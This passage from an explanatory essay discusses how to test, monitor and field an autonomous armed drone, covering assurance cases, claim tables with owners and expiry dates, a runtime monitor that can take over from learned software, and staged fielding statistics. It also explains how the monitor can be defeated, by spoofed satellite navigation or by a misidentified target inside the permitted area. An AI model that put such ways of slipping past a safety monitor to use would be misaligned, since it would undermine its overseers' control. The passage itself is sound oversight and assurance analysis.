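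Supervisability also applies, as the Patriot shootdowns showed, but the study helps least there. It identifies the problem and leaves the remedy to research on human performance. It also notes that approval rates rise both when a system improves and when its users stop checking, so if operators approve 99% of the drone's targets, that number alone doesn't show that the drone is choosing them well.

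### Claim, evidence and argument

The authors' main remedy is the assurance case, a written argument that links test evidence to a stated claim about the system in use. A short one for the example drone might read:

- Claim: the drone will make at most one wrongful attack in 100 uses along a particular coast this summer.
- Evidence: it completed 300 varied trials on a range without a wrongful attack, which gives an upper confidence bound of 1%.
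- Argument: the trials resemble use on the coast, because they involved the same software, cameras, radio delays and operators, and the same kinds of local traffic.

Most disagreements will be about the argument. The Department of Defense advises testers to list "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false, and to answer each one. For example, a reviewer might object that the test range has no glare from the sea. The testers can then fly more trials over water at sunset or limit the claim to the middle of the day.

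"The drone is safe" is too broad for this treatment, because nobody could describe the trials that would support it. Richard and colleagues recommend replacing such claims with narrower ones, and managing the remaining uncertainty with expiry conditions and named owners. For the drone, a force might begin with these:

| Claim | Conditions | Expires | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 wrongful attack in 100 uses | Listed coast, midday, current recogniser | 30 September, or on retraining | Head of the test squadron |
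| The drone turns back before leaving its area | Navigation accurate to 300 metres | On any change to the monitor or autopilot | Chief flight-safety engineer |
| An abort reaches the drone within a second | Current radio, no jamming | When the radio or its software changes | Unit signals officer |
| Operators catch nine wrong labels in ten | One drone each, shifts under four hours | Six months after the operator's last test | Commander of the flying unit |

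The expiry date forces someone to check for changes that might otherwise go unnoticed, such as the enemy buying new decoys. For the date to have any effect, armed flights that rely on a claim have to stop when the claim expires unless its owner renews it. Naming an owner deals with a weakness in the Patriot programme, where testers reported training problems for years but had no power to make anyone fix them.

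A set of narrow claims can still leave a gap. For instance, comparing the table with the drone's hazard list shows that the table has no claim about attacking an approved site in time. Judging the whole case from its parts is also hard, as the Department of Defense acknowledges. If reviewers give each of these four claims an independent 95% chance of being true, there is still a 19% chance that at least one is false.

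### A monitor that can take over

The claim about turning back depends on runtime assurance, the drone's separate, simpler monitor. It works in four steps:

1. The monitor reads the drone's position, height, speed, radio link and weapon status many times a second.
2. It compares these readings with limits that engineers have fixed in advance.
3. If a reading breaks a limit, a switch disconnects the learned software from the controls and disarms the weapon.
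4. A simple fallback program flies the drone home on a preset route.

The monitor doesn't need to predict what the learned software will do, so engineers can use the same monitor with almost any model. But the limits have to leave room for the drone to recover. Suppose it flies at 150 metres a second, needs 1,300 metres to turn away from a boundary, and covers another 75 metres before the switch takes effect. With a navigation error of up to 300 metres, the monitor has to act about 1.7 kilometres inside the boundary. In a permitted area of 10 by 10 kilometres, this leaves about 44 of the 100 square kilometres for normal flight. At half the speed, with equally hard turns, the drone could use about 75 square kilometres.

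The fallback is no help if it relies on a faulty autopilot, like the one on the YFQ-42A. The route home also has to avoid friendly air defences, or be one their crews expect. Those crews could mistake a drone returning without a working radio for a threat, as happened with the Tornado in 2003.

A monitor can't catch a wrong target inside the permitted area. Suppose the recogniser labels a bus as a launcher with 98% confidence, and a tired operator approves the attack. The drone's position, height and speed are within limits and it has a valid approval, so the monitor allows the release. Engineers could add a second recogniser to check the first, but this helps only if the two make mistakes on different images. The monitor would also no longer be simple, so it would need much of the testing it was supposed to reduce.

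False sensor readings can also defeat the monitor. If an enemy transmits fake satellite navigation signals and the monitor has no other source of position, it will check the wrong position against the boundary.

Richard and colleagues recommend similar checks for agents, in which software tests each proposed action against a written rule. They would use these checks mainly to enforce the outer limits of behaviour, because a goal in ordinary language is too vague to prove anything about. For example, engineers can write an exact rule against releasing a weapon outside a specified area, but not one against attacking anything the commander would regret attacking.

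### A fielding plan for the example drone

Some evidence can come only from use, so Richard and colleagues think a force should keep deciding whether to field a system, rather than decide once. The Department of Defense suggests certifying autonomous systems task by task, much as people earn qualifications during training. A plan for the drone's first stage might contain these rules:

| Rule | What the force doesn't know yet |
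|---|---|
| Search one 10-by-10-kilometre stretch of coast, at midday, for two types of launcher | How the recogniser performs on other ground, in other light and with other targets |
| Attack only away from civilian traffic, and fly unarmed drones over busy roads | How often it mistakes ordinary vehicles for launchers |
| Stop for a review after 100 armed uses | Whether the true failure rate is close to the upper confidence bound |
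| Fly no more than two armed drones at once | Whether several drones would make the same mistake together |
| Abort if a vehicle could reach the target before a later abort would take effect | What will move near the target in the last few seconds |
| Record images, labels, scores, approvals and aborts, and photograph each site afterwards | What the drone really hit |
| Ground the fleet after a wrongful attack or a jump in refusals by operators | Whether conditions have changed since the tests |
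| Retest target selection after any change that could affect it | Whether an update has introduced a fault |

**First uses.** Using the drone away from civilians at first protects them, but those first flights provide almost no evidence about how it behaves near traffic. The unarmed flights provide that evidence, because the drone can fly over a busy road with its weapon rack disconnected and record each vehicle it would have requested permission to attack.

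Each stage of fielding can be sized so that it should produce no more than one wrongful attack on average. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, so the first stage can have 100 uses. If all 100 are clean, the total rises to 400 clean trials, the highest plausible failure rate falls to about 0.75%, and the next stage can have 133 uses. Eight clean stages would bring the total to about 3,000, enough to support the claim of at most one wrongful attack in 1,000 uses. However, a use counts only if the drone had something it could have wrongly attacked and analysts confirmed what it hit. The recogniser also has to stay the same throughout, which few programmes would accept for so long.

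Releasing fewer drones at once limits the damage from an error they all share. If low sun one day makes every drone mistake a bus for a launcher, twenty drones in the air together could attack twenty buses before anyone noticed, whereas a pair could attack only two. But sending twenty drones on half-hour flights, one pair at a time, takes five hours. A missile site may also find two drones easy to shoot down, so the force may have to test larger groups against targets on a range before it can use the drone for its main purpose.

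In the earlier example, an abort took effect six seconds after something changed at the target. A bus travelling at 15 metres a second covers 90 metres in that time. If the weapon is dangerous out to 50 metres, operators should approve an attack only when there is no moving vehicle within 140 metres of the target, and abort if one comes closer while there is still time for an abort to work.

Grounding the fleet to investigate a wrongful attack is sensible, but permanently banning the drone after just one is too strict, because even an acceptable drone is likely to make one eventually. If the standard allows one wrongful attack per 1,000 uses, a drone that just meets it has a 63% chance of making at least one in its first 1,000 uses.

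Wrongful attacks should also be too rare to give early warning, so the force needs to count something more common, such as how often operators refuse the drone's proposed targets. Suppose they refused 5% in trials. The unit could pause if they refuse seven or more out of any batch of 50. This rule would trigger a pause in about 1% of batches if the true refusal rate were still 5%, and in about 90% if it had risen to 20%. A low count is less informative, since operators may have stopped checking the targets.

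Monitoring should compare the recogniser's current accuracy with its accuracy in the original trials, not with last month's. Suppose accuracy falls by one percentage point a week, and an alarm sounds only when it is five points below the average of the previous four weeks. That average will always be 2.5 points above the current figure, so the alarm will never sound. If the alarm used the original trials as its baseline, it would sound in the fifth week. Richard and colleagues also warn that a continually updated baseline can hide a slow decline.

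The Department of Defense recommends keeping critical software separate from the rest, so that testers can concentrate on changes to the critical part. The drone's critical software includes the recogniser, the attack planner, the monitor, the weapon lock and the list of friendly positions. A change to other software, such as a new menu colour, needs only a quick check.

Some changes are harder to sort. A seemingly minor one, such as a new video format, could blur the images that the recogniser receives or delay the operator's picture by another second. Testers can look for such effects by running recorded missions through the old and new versions. If the two versions give different results for 40 of 10,000 images, an analyst can examine all 40 in an afternoon. Matching results on the other images don't prove that either version is right, so the new version still needs fresh trials.

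All of this takes staff, and the GAO's survey suggests that some Pentagon projects may have nobody to collect the figures.

### How the plan might fail in war

**Users may go past the limits.** A commander who sees a missile site two kilometres outside the permitted area may well order an attack, especially if the site threatens crewed aircraft. The monitor makes this harder because an operator can't just fly the drone across the boundary. Changing the boundary could require a file signed by the owner of the relevant claim.

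A plan that only prohibits uses will probably fail within the first week, so testers should prepare extensions to the permitted uses in advance. They could test neighbouring areas, evening light and a third type of launcher, and give commanders a list of approved settings. Choosing from this list is much safer than inventing a new rule under pressure, which is what Patriot commanders did when they put their launchers on standby.

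This doesn't help when the urgent target lies outside every setting on the list. The owner of the claim may also report to the commander who wants the attack. Sometimes the commander will be right to take the risk, and the plan can do little more than ensure that someone signs for the risk and that analysts don't count the result as evidence for the original claim.

**Jamming may block the monitoring.** The onboard monitor doesn't need a radio link, and the drone can bring its recordings home, but if it doesn't return, the recordings are lost. Suppose 100 drones fly, 80 return with clean records and 20 disappear. Counting only the 80 gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the rate of wrongful attacks, but all 20 missing drones could have made one. Satellite images may settle some of those cases. The force should treat the rest as unknown and pause if there are too many, although this lets an enemy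 trigger a pause by shooting down drones.

The hazard analysis left open what to do about an enemy who jams the radio link to disarm the drone. One compromise is to let the drone finish an approved attack if it lost the link within the last two seconds, the time it needs to cross the 300 metres that a portable jammer protects. An abort sent in those two seconds wouldn't reach the drone, so the period in which the operator can't prevent an attack grows from six seconds to eight, and the clear distance around the target has to grow from 140 metres to 170. The compromise doesn't work against a jammer with a range of several kilometres. The force would then have to choose whether a drone that loses its link should return home or continue an attack that the operator can't abort.

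**Opponents may exploit the limits.** An enemy that sees a few drones turn back at the same line could park its launchers just beyond it. It could also move them in the evening, or keep a bus within 140 metres of them. The force can keep its limits secret, as Richard and colleagues advise for known decision limits, and switch between several tested areas. It can also have its own staff play the enemy and look for patterns. The Department of Defense recommends continuing this kind of testing after a system enters service.

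Secrecy won't hide the drone's limits for long from an enemy who sees many flights, and it makes outside review harder. It also won't stop an enemy from keeping a launcher beside a civilian bus. Hiding behind civilians can work against any force that tries to spare them, with or without AI, and relaxing the rule would endanger the people in the bus. The drone may still be useful without firing, because a launcher that has to stay beside a bus or outside the search area may be too far away to threaten the aircraft that follow.
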